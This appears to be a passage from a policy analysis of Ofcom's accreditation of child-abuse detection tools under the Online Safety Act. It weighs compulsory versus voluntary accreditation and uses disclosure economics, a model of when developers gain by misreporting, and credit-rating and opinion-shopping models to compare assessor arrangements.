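Parliament could require every developer of detection tools to apply. This would bring in more applicants, but it would not by itself produce good evidence. A reluctant developer could submit the form, leave the questions on Performance Metrics blank and fail on purpose. The law would also need to require developers to provide the evidence, with penalties for withholding it.

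A mandatory scheme would also need to cover supply, because accreditation does not oblige a vendor to sell. A platform that receives a notice cannot lawfully run proprietary software without a licence, so a vendor forced through accreditation could defeat the purpose by refusing to grant one. Parliament would then have to consider compulsory licensing and a way to set the price. Compulsory licensing would intrude on a vendor much more than requiring it to apply for accreditation.

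Ofcom could also start the assessment itself. This might not require new legislation, because section 125(12) defines accredited technology by who accredited it and against which standards, and does not mention an application or the developer's consent. Ofcom's plans assume that a developer will apply, and it says that it cannot compel anyone to go through the process. Whether it could assess a tool without the developer's help is a separate question.

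The audit is the obstacle to assessing a tool without its developer, because an assessor cannot reconstruct years of development records from outside. The assessor can still test the tool's error rate if it can get a working copy. Ofcom could use an information notice to obtain some of the missing records, but it is uncertain whether it could assemble a whole application this way for an unwilling developer. Regulator-led assessment would work best for open-source tools, because the assessor can inspect the code and platforms can run the tool without permission, though somebody would still have to maintain it.

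Parliament could instead ban vendors from supplying unaccredited detection tools to British platforms. Vendors that wanted British customers would then have to provide convincing evidence. But unless Ofcom had accredited enough tools first, the ban would immediately deprive platforms of products they buy to follow the Codes.

A transition period would help, but it might have to be long. If twenty vendors applied and the assessor could handle five at a time, the last group would finish after 16 to 36 months, based on PUBLIC's estimate of 4 to 9 months per accreditation. A rule about sales would also not cover in-house tools, which nobody sells. To cover them, Parliament would have to regulate use, and a platform might respond by switching off a tool it had adopted voluntarily.

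### Accrediting a method instead of a product

Cyacomb's proposal would stop accreditation from depending on individual developers' decisions, without forcing any of them to apply. As Ofcom summarises it, Cyacomb argued that people normally use "technology" to mean something more general than a product. Hash matching is a technology, and companies package it into tools. Cyacomb thought that Ofcom's narrower usage might distort the intention of the Act. If Ofcom could accredit hash matching in general, no single vendor could hold up a notice by not applying, because the notice could require hash matching whether the platform bought a product, wrote its own or downloaded free code.

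Ofcom's best legal argument is that section 121 omits the words "kind of", because courts often presume that a change of wording within a statute is deliberate. Ofcom also said it was unclear how Cyacomb's reading would work for best-endeavours notices. This is a reasonable point, since a platform told to develop technology will end up with a particular piece of software, and someone has to decide whether that software meets the standards.

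Ofcom's third argument, from section 231(11), is weaker. Ofcom said the provision appeared to support its reading because it treats accredited technology as an example of content identification technology. But hash matching in general is also an example, so the provision seems to fit either view.

Ofcom objected on practical grounds that the standards exist to check whether a developer has assured the accuracy of its own tool. How much this matters depends on the method. Two competent programs that look for exact copies of the same files should give almost identical results, and most of their errors will come from the database. Ofcom does not accredit databases, though it says it can specify one in a notice. Auditing each product therefore adds little information about false positives in exact matching.

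The objection is stronger for perceptual hashing, where the developer chooses how similar two images must be to count as a match. It is stronger still for classifiers, because two companies can use the same type of neural network and get very different error rates after training it on different images. If Ofcom accredited "image classifiers" in general, it could order a platform to use an inaccurate one.

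Some of what Cyacomb wanted is possible under Ofcom's reading. A charity or public body could maintain a free hash-matching program, submit it for accreditation and let any platform use it. Ofcom would still be accrediting a product, but it would have a hash-matching tool even if no commercial vendor applied. This would not help with classifiers, which are expensive to train and often require images that few organisations may lawfully hold.

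### Arguments about compulsion

The main argument for making developers apply is that a private company should not be able to limit a public power by choosing not to. Parliament gave Ofcom the power to order the use of accurate tools against very serious crimes. Under the present scheme, developers can block the use of that power for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as cost or commercial strategy.

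The opposing argument is that Parliament also created the accreditation requirement, which limits what Ofcom can impose on platforms and their users, and that a limit can work properly even if it prevents some orders. This argument is weaker because the limit can depend on a developer's budget for paperwork, which has little to do with users' rights or whether the tool would wrongly flag a family photograph.

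Someone concerned about users' rights could also consistently oppose a duty to apply for accreditation and support a rule against using unaccredited tools. The duty would give Ofcom more tools that it could order platforms to use, including on private messages, so people who worry about scanning would have reason to oppose it. The rule would protect users from errors in the systems that platforms adopt voluntarily or under the Codes.

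The Act's reach is a legal obstacle to both. It regulates user-to-user and search services with links to the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of British users, wherever the provider is based. An independent vendor may have business customers but no users of its own. Ofcom cannot give itself power over such vendors by rewriting its guidance, so Parliament would need to define a new class of regulated companies and decide whether a general-purpose AI model that can recognise abuse images counts as a detection tool.

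Foreign developers would be harder to compel than foreign platforms. A vendor in California with one small British customer could drop that customer. Parliament could instead require platforms to buy only from vendors that cooperate with assessment, but this would be close to making accreditation a condition of sale and could empty the market in the same way.

Trade secrets are another reason for caution. Google warned Ofcom that accreditation could expose secret methods and help offenders evade detection, especially if Ofcom passed the work to an outside assessor. Developers that share this concern can stay out of a voluntary scheme, but a compulsory scheme would have to protect their information well enough to justify removing that choice. Ofcom already makes companies answer information notices about their detection technology, so the concern doesn't rule out compulsion. But an accreditation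 file would contain more detail, and more people might read it.

Compulsion would burden small firms more heavily relative to their income, and it would remove Ofcom's reason for not examining developers' costs in detail. Ofcom must consider how its own proposals affect small and micro businesses, and since April 2026 it has also had to consider economic growth when it regulates online safety. If Parliament imposed the obligation, ministers would face the same question about cost. They could exempt small vendors, but that would leave out some of the specialists whose tools Ofcom might most want to see.

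A duty limited to large platforms would avoid several of these problems. Parliament could require a large platform to submit its in-house tool when Ofcom is considering a notice against the platform. Ofcom already regulates these companies, including those based abroad, and they can afford the paperwork. Their tools process British users' posts, so the assessment would protect people already exposed to the tools' errors. The duty would not cover independent vendors or make any platform share its software with a competitor, so Ofcom would still depend on voluntary applications for tools it could order other platforms to use.

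## Why developers apply, stay out or misreport: economic theory

A duty to apply would be unnecessary if developers of good tools applied voluntarily and everyone inferred that the remaining tools were worse. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that a seller who can prove its product's quality for free will do so, because buyers will assume the worst if it stays silent. Economists call this unravelling.

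### Why silence can be bad news

In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can disclose as little as it likes but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller writes "at least six apples" on the label, the box must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A box with no label must be empty. The argument works even with only one seller, as when a product is new and nobody else makes it yet.

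The same reasoning can apply to detection tools. Suppose that tools of quality 90, 60 and 30 are equally common, and that platforms pay £1,000 for each point of quality they expect. Each developer knows its own tool's quality and can prove it. If nobody discloses, platforms expect the average quality of 60 and pay £60,000 for any tool. The table shows what the developer with the best tool among those yet to disclose gains by disclosing at each stage.

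| Tools still silent | Price of a silent tool | Gain from disclosing if it is free | Gain if it costs £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 60 and 30 | £60,000 | £30,000 | £10,000 |
| 60 and 30 | £45,000 | £15,000 | −£5,000 |
| 30 only | £30,000 | £0 | −£20,000 |

When disclosure is free, developers with a 90 disclose, and the price of a tool whose developer stays silent falls to £45,000. Developers with a 60 then do better by disclosing too. Only developers with a 30 stay silent, so platforms know that any developer who doesn't disclose has a 30.

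Milgrom reached the same result for any interested party that gives evidence to a decision-maker, including a regulated firm that wants to influence its regulator. In his model the seller can withhold results but cannot misreport them, and the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" about anything missing.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few results. If a developer has run 30 tests and the assessor can read three, the developer submits its best three. An assessor that knows about the other 27 isn't misled, because it assumes that none of them was better than the worst of the three it saw. Milgrom assumed that the buyer knows how many results exist, and didn't explore the case where the buyer doesn't. An assessor that doesn't know how many tests the developer ran could mistake the best three for the whole record, so it should ask.

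### Where the argument fails

Proving quality usually costs money. An applicant to Ofcom has to assemble evidence on sixteen Objectives and probably pay for independent verification. The last column of the table shows what happens if the proof costs £20,000. Developers with a 90 still disclose, because they keep £70,000 instead of £60,000. Developers with a 60 would keep only £40,000 by disclosing, so they stay silent and get £45,000. Because only developers with a 90 disclose, platforms cannot tell a 60 from a 30. Grossman acknowledged that his result fails when disclosure is costly and urged "extreme caution" in drawing policy from it.

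The outcome also depends on what platforms expect. If they already assumed that every tool whose developer stayed silent was a 30, they would pay only £30,000 for one. A developer with a 60 would then disclose and keep £40,000. The same tools and the same cost can therefore lead to lasting disclosure or lasting silence, and a new scheme starts from silence because it has no accredited tools.

Platforms may also be unable to tell whether a silent developer has any evidence to disclose. Economists trace this explanation to Dye (1985), who asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. Suppose there are twelve developers, four each with tools of quality 90, 60 and 30, and half of each group have never tested their tools. Those with results of 90 or 60 disclose them. The silent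 group is then six developers without results, whose tools average 60, and two who know their tools score 30. Each of their tools sells for the group's average value, £52,500, so the two developers with bad results gain £22,500 each by keeping quiet.

The right remedy depends on which of these problems is causing the silence. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models both for company managers. It finds that when a company's shares become easier to trade, managers disclose more if cost was holding them back, but may disclose less if investors were unsure whether the managers had any information. For detection tools, a subsidy would help with the cost of applying but would do little about hidden results. Ofcom could uncover those by using an information notice to ask what tests a developer has run.

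Unravelling also depends on buyers drawing the right inference from silence. If platforms kept paying £60,000 for any silent tool, a developer whose tool was worth £30,000 would get twice that by staying silent. Dranove and Jin's (2010) review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treats the lack of unravelling in real markets as a central puzzle. Researchers have since tested in the laboratory whether people draw the right inference from silence.

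Some developers may withhold information even when disclosing it costs nothing and buyers are rational. The economists V. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao showed that better information can make customers more sensitive to price, which forces competing firms to charge less. Two vendors of classifiers might therefore both prefer that platforms not be able to compare their tools on an official list.

A further difficulty with Ofcom's scheme is that the regulator cannot penalise developers for staying silent. In the theory, a sceptical buyer pays less for a product whose seller says nothing. Ofcom is not a buyer, and it cannot order a platform to use an unaccredited tool, whatever it thinks of the tool. Only customers can penalise silence, and they have little reason to do so while no tool is accredited and Ofcom says that accreditation is not an endorsement.

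### Why a certifier may reveal only a pass

Under the Act, a tool is either accredited or not. Many private certifiers also report only a pass, and Lizzeri (1999) offers an explanation in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*. He studied a certifier that has no competitors and chooses how much to tell buyers. In a class of markets, it profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

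The three tools show how this can happen. Suppose developers can prove quality only through the certifier, and the fee is their only cost. If the certifier publishes exact scores, it earns most by charging almost £30,000, which developers with a 90 or a 60 will pay, and it collects almost £60,000 for every three tools on the market. If it reveals only whether a tool scored at least 60, platforms will pay £75,000 for a tool that passed and £30,000 for any other. The certifier can then charge almost £45,000 and collect almost £90,000. A developer with a 60 will pay the higher fee because platforms can no longer tell its tool from one that scored 90, and a developer with a 90 will pay it because it has no other way to prove its quality.

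A pass mark can also help a regulator attract applicants, even if, like Ofcom, it is not trying to maximise its income. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, observe that voluntary labels tend to be pass/fail while mandatory ones give exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the actual figures. In the example, suppose applying costs £20,000, the pass mark is 60, and developers with a 90 or a 60 both apply. Each keeps £55,000, compared with £30,000 for a tool without a pass, so neither wants to drop out. Platforms learn less about the best tools, but they can tell which ones are poor.

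*Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) argues that a regulator that wants the market to learn as much as possible may prefer a less precise test, because more sellers will then seek certification. This gives some support to Ofcom's decision to drop independent performance testing in the hope of attracting applicants. But dishonesty is a bigger problem than imprecision, because developers exaggerate in their own favour, while random errors in a test are as likely to hurt them as help them.

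A pass mark does little to encourage improvement above the minimum. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that Lizzeri's result applies when quality is already fixed, and that a certifier has to reveal information if it wants producers to invest in quality. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the information they provide, and that a public authority could improve on the result by raising the standard. A monopoly certifier would also set a higher standard, but to maximise revenue, and fewer sellers would take the test.

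### What vendors and platforms stand to gain

For an independent vendor, accreditation is worth the extra business it brings. A Technology Notice could turn a reluctant platform into a customer. Suppose a vendor expects a 20% chance of a notice for which its tool would be suitable. If the platform can choose between this tool and one accredited competitor, the vendor might have a 50% chance of winning a contract that would bring £1 million in profit. Its expected gain from accreditation is then £100,000. If applying costs £150,000, the vendor stays out, even if its tool is good.

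Without an accredited competitor, the same vendor would expect to gain £200,000 and would apply. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a voluntary scheme might attract only one applicant for each type of tool. Ofcom can more easily justify ordering a platform to use a more accurate tool, so the vendor's expected gain rises with accuracy, though perhaps not by enough to cover the cost of applying.

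A platform that owns a good tool may lose by having it accredited, because Ofcom could then tell the platform how to use it. If Ofcom ordered rivals to use the tool, the platform might earn licence fees or see a competitor's costs rise, but that benefit is uncertain.

Something similar applies to tools that platforms build under a best-endeavours notice. According to Mondaq's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*, a summary of Ofcom's guidance, Ofcom will not compel a platform to share technology it developed in response to a notice. This protects the platform's investment, but a successful tool may then help only the platform that built it.

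A platform that expects a notice anyway would probably rather be ordered to use its own tool, which its engineers already understand, than to install a vendor's. This matters only once a vendor has an accredited tool that Ofcom could require, so the first successful vendor could prompt platforms to apply too, unless their own tools already work well enough to make a notice unlikely.

A platform may therefore prefer to stay out whether its classifier is excellent or useless, so Ofcom should not assume that a tool is bad just because the platform has not applied.

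### When lying pays

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that sellers cannot lie, but an assessor that only reads documents cannot rely on that assumption. Suppose a developer's tool would fail if the developer reported honestly. Let $V$ be the value to the developer of passing, $q$ the chance that the assessor catches a false report, and $L$ the developer's further loss if caught, such as a fine or the departure of existing customers.

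If the developer reports honestly, it gains nothing. If it lies, it gains $V$ with probability $1-q$ and loses $L$ with probability $q$. Lying therefore pays on average when

$$(1-q)V - qL > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{V}{V+L}$$

Suppose passing is worth £500,000 to a developer, and a developer caught lying fails and loses a further £1.5 million. Lying then pays on average only if the assessor catches fewer than 25% of false reports (£500,000 divided by the £2 million total). It brings an average gain of £100,000 if the assessor catches 20%, and an average loss of £100,000 if it catches 30%. With no further loss, lying pays unless detection is certain.

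A weak assessor needs very large penalties to deter false reports. If it catches only one in twenty, $L$ has to exceed £9.5 million to deter a developer that would gain £500,000 by passing. The formula also assumes that a developer fails if caught, which would not always happen under the grading rules Ofcom recommended in May 2026.

Large penalties can also deter honest developers, because assessors make mistakes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the assessor wrongly accuses an honest applicant with a good tool. Before the cost of applying, the applicant expects to gain £490,000 if there is no further penalty, but only £300,000 if the penalty is £9.5 million. A cautious firm might decide not to apply because of that risk.

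Better detection avoids much of this problem. If an independent test would always expose an inadequate tool, the assessor doesn't need to test every applicant's tool. With $V$ at £500,000 and $L$ at £1.5 million, testing a random sample of slightly more than a quarter of the tools would be enough, as long as developers didn't know in advance which ones the assessor would choose. This would cost less than testing them all, although the assessor would still need a lawful set of test data.

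Grossman suggested another solution for products whose quality buyers cannot check before paying. The seller can offer a warranty that depends on something buyers can observe later. For example, a vendor might promise to compensate a platform if the tool's false positive rate in use exceeded the reported rate. A vendor with a poor tool would expect to pay out more often, so platforms should be suspicious of a vendor that refused to make the promise.

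Warranties would work better for false positives than for missed illegal content, because moderators can review what a tool flags but may never see what it misses. The vendor would also need protection from the platform's decisions. In Grossman's basic model, the buyer cannot affect whether the product fails, but a platform could cause more false positives by lowering the score at which the tool flags an item.

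### Optional and compulsory schemes

The choice of regime affects $V$, and therefore the incentives to apply and to lie. If accreditation is optional and carries no endorsement, its value comes mainly from the chance of a notice. If customers treat it as a mark of quality, it is worth more. If vendors cannot sell without it, it is worth all the profit they make in the British market. The table uses invented values for $V$, including the £100,000 from the vendor example, and keeps $L$ at £1.5 million in the third column.

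| Scheme | Value of passing | Lying pays if detection is below | Further loss needed if the assessor catches 10% of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, no endorsement | £100,000 | 6% | £0.9 million |
| Optional, valued by customers | £500,000 | 25% | £4.5 million |
| Condition of sale | £2 million | 57% | £18 million |

These figures leave out the cost of applying. If it is £150,000, a vendor in the first row doesn't apply, whether its tool is good or bad. The scheme then receives few false reports, but it also misses the good tools. Making accreditation a condition of sale brings in the vendor with a good tool, but it also gives the vendor with a bad tool £2 million to gain from a successful lie. If Parliament moved to such a scheme and kept an audit that rarely detects lies, there would be more applications, but each would be less trustworthy.

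Developers also have more reason to improve their tools when a pass is worth more. Suppose the assessor catches 25% of false reports and the developer of an inadequate tool could fix it. Under the optional scheme in the first row, the developer would spend up to £100,000 on improvements, the full value of a pass. If a pass were a condition of sale, lying would bring an average gain of £1.125 million and an honest pass would be worth £2 million. The developer would therefore spend up to the difference, £875,000, on improvements, and would lie if they cost more than that. A condition of sale could therefore produce both more improvement and more lying, depending on how expensive the tools are to fix.

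A duty to apply that doesn't affect sales leaves $V$ unchanged. It brings in developers without giving them more reason to exaggerate, but some will want to fail. Passing has a negative value for a platform that fears an order, so the platform might understate its tool's performance. This is hard to deter because an application with little evidence may contain no false statements. Any duty to apply would need an assessor that can detect missing as well as exaggerated evidence.

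Developers would still make these calculations if the law made disclosure compulsory. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms weigh the costs and benefits of complying even when they face penalties for withholding material information. Grossman also warned that broad disclosure laws can backfire. A seller that fears a lawsuit over an omission may disclose so much, including irrelevant material, that buyers struggle to find what matters. A developer under a similar duty could hide a bad test result in thousands of pages. Specific questions, such as how many tests the developer ran and what each one found, would reduce this risk.

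Economic theory provides one strong argument for making accreditation compulsory. A developer deciding whether to apply considers its own profit, but not the benefit to people whom a bad tool might wrongly report to the police. Those people don't buy the tool and can't pay the developer to prove its accuracy. Developers may therefore not provide enough evidence, even when the benefit to society as a whole would justify the cost.

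More certification does not always help. In the first example, a developer who stayed silent about a 60 got £15,000 less for the same tool once the developers with 90s disclosed. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim found that certification can make the market for uncertified goods collapse and leave people worse off overall. Something similar could happen if platforms stopped buying useful tools from small vendors that could not afford to apply.

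### What the model leaves out

Grossman assumed that a seller would never deal with the same buyer again, because this gives the seller the greatest incentive to mislead. Real vendors often want repeat business. Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989) builds on a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers maintain high quality because they expect profits from future sales. In the formula for lying, those future profits are part of $L$. An established vendor with many customers may have far more to lose from a scandal than a start-up close to bankruptcy.

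Reputation deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie. A vendor with £10 million of future business at stake can still gain by exaggerating if nobody will check its figures. Repeated applications would do more to deter misreporting if the assessor compared each reported error rate with the rate platforms later observed. Employees who report misconduct also increase the chance of detection, even when the assessor sees only documents.

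The formula also assumes that developers care only about money and know whether their tools are adequate. Many people will not lie even when lying would be profitable, and an executive may fear prison more than any fine. Other developers will submit wrong figures that they believe are correct, perhaps because some of their test images also appeared in the training data. Penalties for lying won't correct these mistakes, but an independent test could.

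Nobody has measured $V$, $q$ or $L$ for detection tools. Ofcom could estimate the cost of applying by asking developers, and the value of passing from the contracts that follow the first notices. The chance of detection is harder to estimate, because there is no record of the lies that went undetected. The assessor could learn something about it by independently testing a random sample of tools that had passed and counting how many fell short of their reported results.

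## Opinion-shopping and the effect of a single assessor: economic theory

The formula for when a developer gains from lying assumed that the developer applies once, to one assessor. With opinion-shopping, a developer can approach several assessors, so an inadequate tool may pass without any lying if just one of them approves it by mistake.

### How shopping raises the chance of a wrong pass

Suppose there are five assessors, each of which wrongly passes an inadequate tool 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them passes the tool is

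$$1-(1-0.1)^5 \approx 0.41$$

A developer that tries all five and keeps quiet about the refusals therefore succeeds 41% of the time.

Shopping also lets good tools pass after an assessor has wrongly refused them. Suppose 100 developers apply, half of them with adequate tools, and each assessor passes an adequate tool 90% of the time and an inadequate one 10% of the time. If each developer can apply only once, 45 adequate tools and 5 inadequate ones pass, so 10% of the accredited tools are inadequate. If every developer can try all five assessors, nearly all 50 adequate tools pass, but so do about 20 inadequate ones, and the inadequate share rises to 29%.

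These figures assume that the assessors make mistakes independently. If the same forged document would fool all five, a developer gains nothing by trying the other four, and its chance of passing stays at 10%. If the assessors share one verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, its chance is about 25%. In an audit, every assessor reads the developer's own file, so their mistakes would probably overlap a lot. Assessors that tested the tool on different data would disagree more often, so a developer would gain more from shopping around.

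Assessors may also differ in strictness. Suppose the five wrongly pass 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of inadequate tools. A developer that knows these rates can apply only to the most lenient assessor and have a 30% chance of getting an inadequate tool passed. Trying all five raises the chance to 53%. A rule against multiple applications would stop the developer from trying all five, but not from choosing the most lenient.

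A late pass is much less convincing when refusals must be disclosed. The table is again based on five equally strict assessors and a pool of applicants, half of whom have adequate tools.

| Refusals before the pass | Chance that the tool is adequate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 1% |

One refusal cancels out one pass, so a reader who sees both knows no more than before the developer applied. Under the Act, however, legal status depends only on whether a tool is accredited, so a tool that passed after three refusals would have the same status as one that passed on its first attempt. Ofcom could still count the refusals against the tool when deciding whether a notice was proportionate.

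### Honest assessors that disagree

Bond issuers have paid credit rating agencies to grade their bonds since the 1970s, but ratings became inflated only much later. In a 2009 model, Skreta and Veldkamp attributed the inflation to the growing complexity of the assets. Each agency in their model gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, but the issuer publishes only the forecasts it likes, and buyers take them at face value.

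Choosing the better of two scores inflates the result more when a tool is complex. Suppose a tool deserves a score of 60, and two honest assessors each independently miss by 5 points, equally often too high and too low. If the developer publishes the better score, it averages 62.5. If the tool is harder to judge and the assessors miss by 20 points, the published score averages 70, which is 10 points too high even though neither assessor is biased.

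By this reasoning, developers of classifiers would gain more from opinion-shopping than developers of exact hash-matching tools, who would gain little because two competent assessors should nearly agree about their tools.

Opinion-shopping can do harm even when buyers are not naive. In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) assumed that investors are rational but cannot see which agencies an issuer has contacted. If investors know that a rating exists, the issuer has to disclose it, because they would assume the worst about a hidden one. If they are unsure, issuers can suppress bad ratings, much as developers could hide bad test results in Dye's model. Investors allow for the bias when they decide what to pay, but they still learn less from the ratings and so make worse investments. Buyers' scepticism therefore can't replace a public record of which developers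 applied to which assessors.

### Assessors that want the developer's business

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2012) models credit rating agencies that may lie. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency sets its fee, privately learns something about the investment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes that rating, and it never pays for a bad one. Some investors understand these incentives, while others trust whatever rating they see. If a highly rated investment defaults and investors discover that the agency lied, the agency loses its future business.

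An agency with bad news therefore compares the fee with what it might lose. Let $F$ be the fee, $e$ the chance that the bad news is correct, $p$ the chance that a bad investment defaults, and $R$ the value of the agency's future business. It inflates the rating if

$$F > e \times p \times R$$

For an assessor of detection tools, $p$ would be the chance that a bad tool causes a scandal. With a fee of £50,000, an $e$ of 80% and a $p$ of 10%, the assessor gains by passing a tool it believes is bad unless the assessor's future business is worth at least £625,000. The problem is worse with large developers and repeat customers, because the assessor has more to gain by pleasing them.

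Bolton and colleagues found that one truthful agency serves the market better than two, even though two ratings contain more information than one. With two agencies, the issuer can show trusting investors the better rating and hide the other, so those investors don't get the extra information. The result holds only if enough investors are trusting.

However, a single agency is not always better. Two truthful agencies do better than one that inflates its ratings, and agencies that inflate their ratings are worse than none. Appointing a single assessor would therefore be a mistake if that assessor had a reason to pass everybody.

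Economists also disagree about whether competition makes agencies less honest. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a monopolist has more to gain immediately from an inflated rating, but it probably also has more future business to lose. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) found that agencies inflate ratings more when they compete, and that this lowers welfare.

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main credit rating agencies under which issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings but leaves issuers free to hide bad ones. Requiring issuers to disclose every rating would stop that, and the two rules together produce the best possible outcome. In practice, an issuer might still ask an agency informally what rating to expect before requesting one.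 An agency paid in advance also has less reason to work hard, so Bolton and colleagues wanted a regulator to supervise its methods.

They considered another rule, under which an issuer must buy ratings from both agencies. Neither agency's income then depends on its verdict, and investors see both ratings. A scheme that required a tool to pass two independent assessors would work similarly. If each assessor wrongly passes 10% of inadequate tools, only 1% of inadequate tools would pass both. But if each also wrongly refuses 10% of adequate tools, 19% of adequate tools would fail at least one assessment, and every applicant would need two assessments.

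### Choosing how strict an assessor to face

A seller may prefer a stricter certifier, because buyers may ignore an endorsement that is too easy to get. Lerner and Tirole (2006) examined this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their model, the owner of a technology chooses among certifiers that sympathise with its interests to different degrees. A stricter certifier is less likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement is more likely to persuade users.

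Suppose a tool's hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and platforms adopt a tool only if its known merits plus its expected hidden quality come to at least zero. If a tool's known merits are −2, its developer can choose an assessor that passes every tool with hidden quality above −6. Tools that pass have an average hidden quality of 2, just enough for platforms to adopt them, and the developer's tool has an 80% chance of passing. If the tool's known merits are −8, platforms will adopt it only if tools that pass have an average hidden quality of at least 8. The developer then needs an assessor with a cut-off of 6, and the tool's chance of passing is only 20%.

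The developer with the more attractive tool can therefore choose a friendlier assessor. Lerner and Tirole also found that regulation cannot improve on the private choice when a technology is only mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes society worse off when the technology is very attractive. These results count against appointing a single assessor, at least where sceptical users can refuse to adopt a tool that a lenient assessor has endorsed.

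Some evidence suggests that technology owners behave this way. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) compared nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards. As the theory predicts, bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as free licences for users. The relationship was weaker in fields with few competing bodies. The sample was not random, and it left out bodies that had already closed.

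Unlike the users in the model, a platform under a Technology Notice from Ofcom has to install an accredited tool whether or not it trusts the assessor, so a developer seeking that business would lose nothing by choosing the most lenient assessor available. Only Ofcom could penalise leniency, by declining to put the tool in a notice. If Ofcom let developers choose among assessors, it would have to be at least as sceptical as the users in the model.

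Publishing refusals can also harm buyers when assessors differ in strictness. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, modelled sellers who apply to a demanding certifier first and move down to an easier one if refused, as academics do with journals. When refusals are hidden, buyers suspect that anything with the easier certificate has already failed elsewhere, so more sellers try the demanding certifier first. If refusals become public, some sellers go straight to the easier certifier. Sellers as a group benefit, but buyers may be worse off because they can no longer distinguish an excellent product from an acceptable one. Farhi and colleagues add that the case for disclosure is stronger if buyers are naive.

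The drawback matters little for a scheme with one pass mark, because developers have no higher certificate to seek. It would matter if Ofcom later introduced grades of accreditation with different assessors for each.

### What a single assessor removes

If Ofcom appoints a single assessor or does the work itself, a developer cannot choose its assessor, and no assessor can win customers by being lenient. In the example with assessors of different strictness, the developer would no longer be able to get a 30% chance of passing by choosing the most lenient assessor, or a 53% chance of passing at least one by trying all five.

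Changing who pays the assessors would not be enough. Reilly and Klerman (2016), in *Forum Selling*, observed that some judges want to hear more cases, for prestige, re-election or the benefit of the local area. Where plaintiffs can choose the court, those judges have a reason to favour plaintiffs. Farhi and colleagues likewise attributed certifiers' secrecy about refusals to sellers choosing their certifiers, whether or not they also pay them. An assessor funded by Ofcom could still try to please developers if its budget or standing depended on how many applied.

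The way an assessor is paid still matters when there is only one assessor. A sole contractor that earned a bonus for each accredited tool would have a reason to pass bad ones, like the monopolist that inflates ratings in the credit rating model. An upfront fee for each application would remove that incentive, though the contractor might then do as little work as possible.

A single assessor also keeps a complete record of past refusals, which five competing assessors would have to share with one another.

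### What a single assessor leaves in place

A developer can still apply more than once. If the assessor's mistakes are random, for instance because different staff grade each application, at least one of five attempts again succeeds 41% of the time. Five attempts would take longer, since PUBLIC's estimate of 4 to 9 months per accreditation implies 20 to 45 months. The developer may also learn from each refusal how to write a more convincing file without improving the tool. The assessor could reduce this problem by asking what has changed since the last application and judging the new evidence together with the old.

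A single assessor's mistakes can affect every tool. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assessor adopts a flawed method that passes any tool, and twenty developers with inadequate tools apply. On average, two wrongly pass whether one assessor handles them all or five independent assessors handle four each. But the chance that all twenty pass is 10% with one assessor and 1 in 100,000 with five, although with five there is a 41% chance that at least one adopts a flawed method. Several assessors can also discover mistakes by comparing verdicts on the same tool.

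Developers may also gain influence over the assessor, which economists call capture. People who understand detection tools often work for the companies that make them, so an assessor may recruit from those companies, or its staff may hope to be hired by them. Five assessors could also be captured, but in a single-assessor scheme a developer could affect every verdict by influencing one body. But journalists and Parliament can watch one body more easily than five, so the net effect is unclear.

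Waiting times depend more on staffing than on the number of assessors. In a standard queueing model, applications arrive at random and one team handles them one at a time. If the team is busy 80% of the time, the average applicant waits four times as long as an assessment takes, or two years for a six-month assessment. At 95%, the wait is nineteen times as long as an assessment. One body that pools its staff should clear applications faster than five bodies with the same total staff, because nobody sits idle while another team has a backlog. But competing assessors can earn more by hiring when demand rises, while a regulator has to find the budget.

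Ofcom also has a stake in the verdicts. It cannot order a platform to use a tool until one has passed, so a regulator eager to use this power may be tempted to lower its standards. In the credit rating formula, being able to use the power would take the place of the fee. Ofcom has described an empty list as an acceptable outcome, which suggests the temptation is not overwhelming, but it also set its proposed standards no higher than necessary to encourage applications. An outside assessor would be less tempted, unless it expected Ofcom to renew its contract only if enough tools passed.

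A cautious regulator might instead have the opposite bias and refuse good tools. Newspapers will probably blame Ofcom if an accredited tool wrongly exposes a parent to a police investigation, but few people will ever know if a refused tool would have found abuse images.

### Assigning several assessors at random

Ofcom could appoint several assessors and draw one at random for each application. Developers could not choose their assessor, so an assessor could not attract more work by being lenient. An experiment on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat later tested random assignment together with other changes.

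The table compares the arrangements when a tool is inadequate, using the five assessors that wrongly pass between 2% and 30% of such tools. It assumes their mistakes are otherwise independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that an inadequate tool passes |
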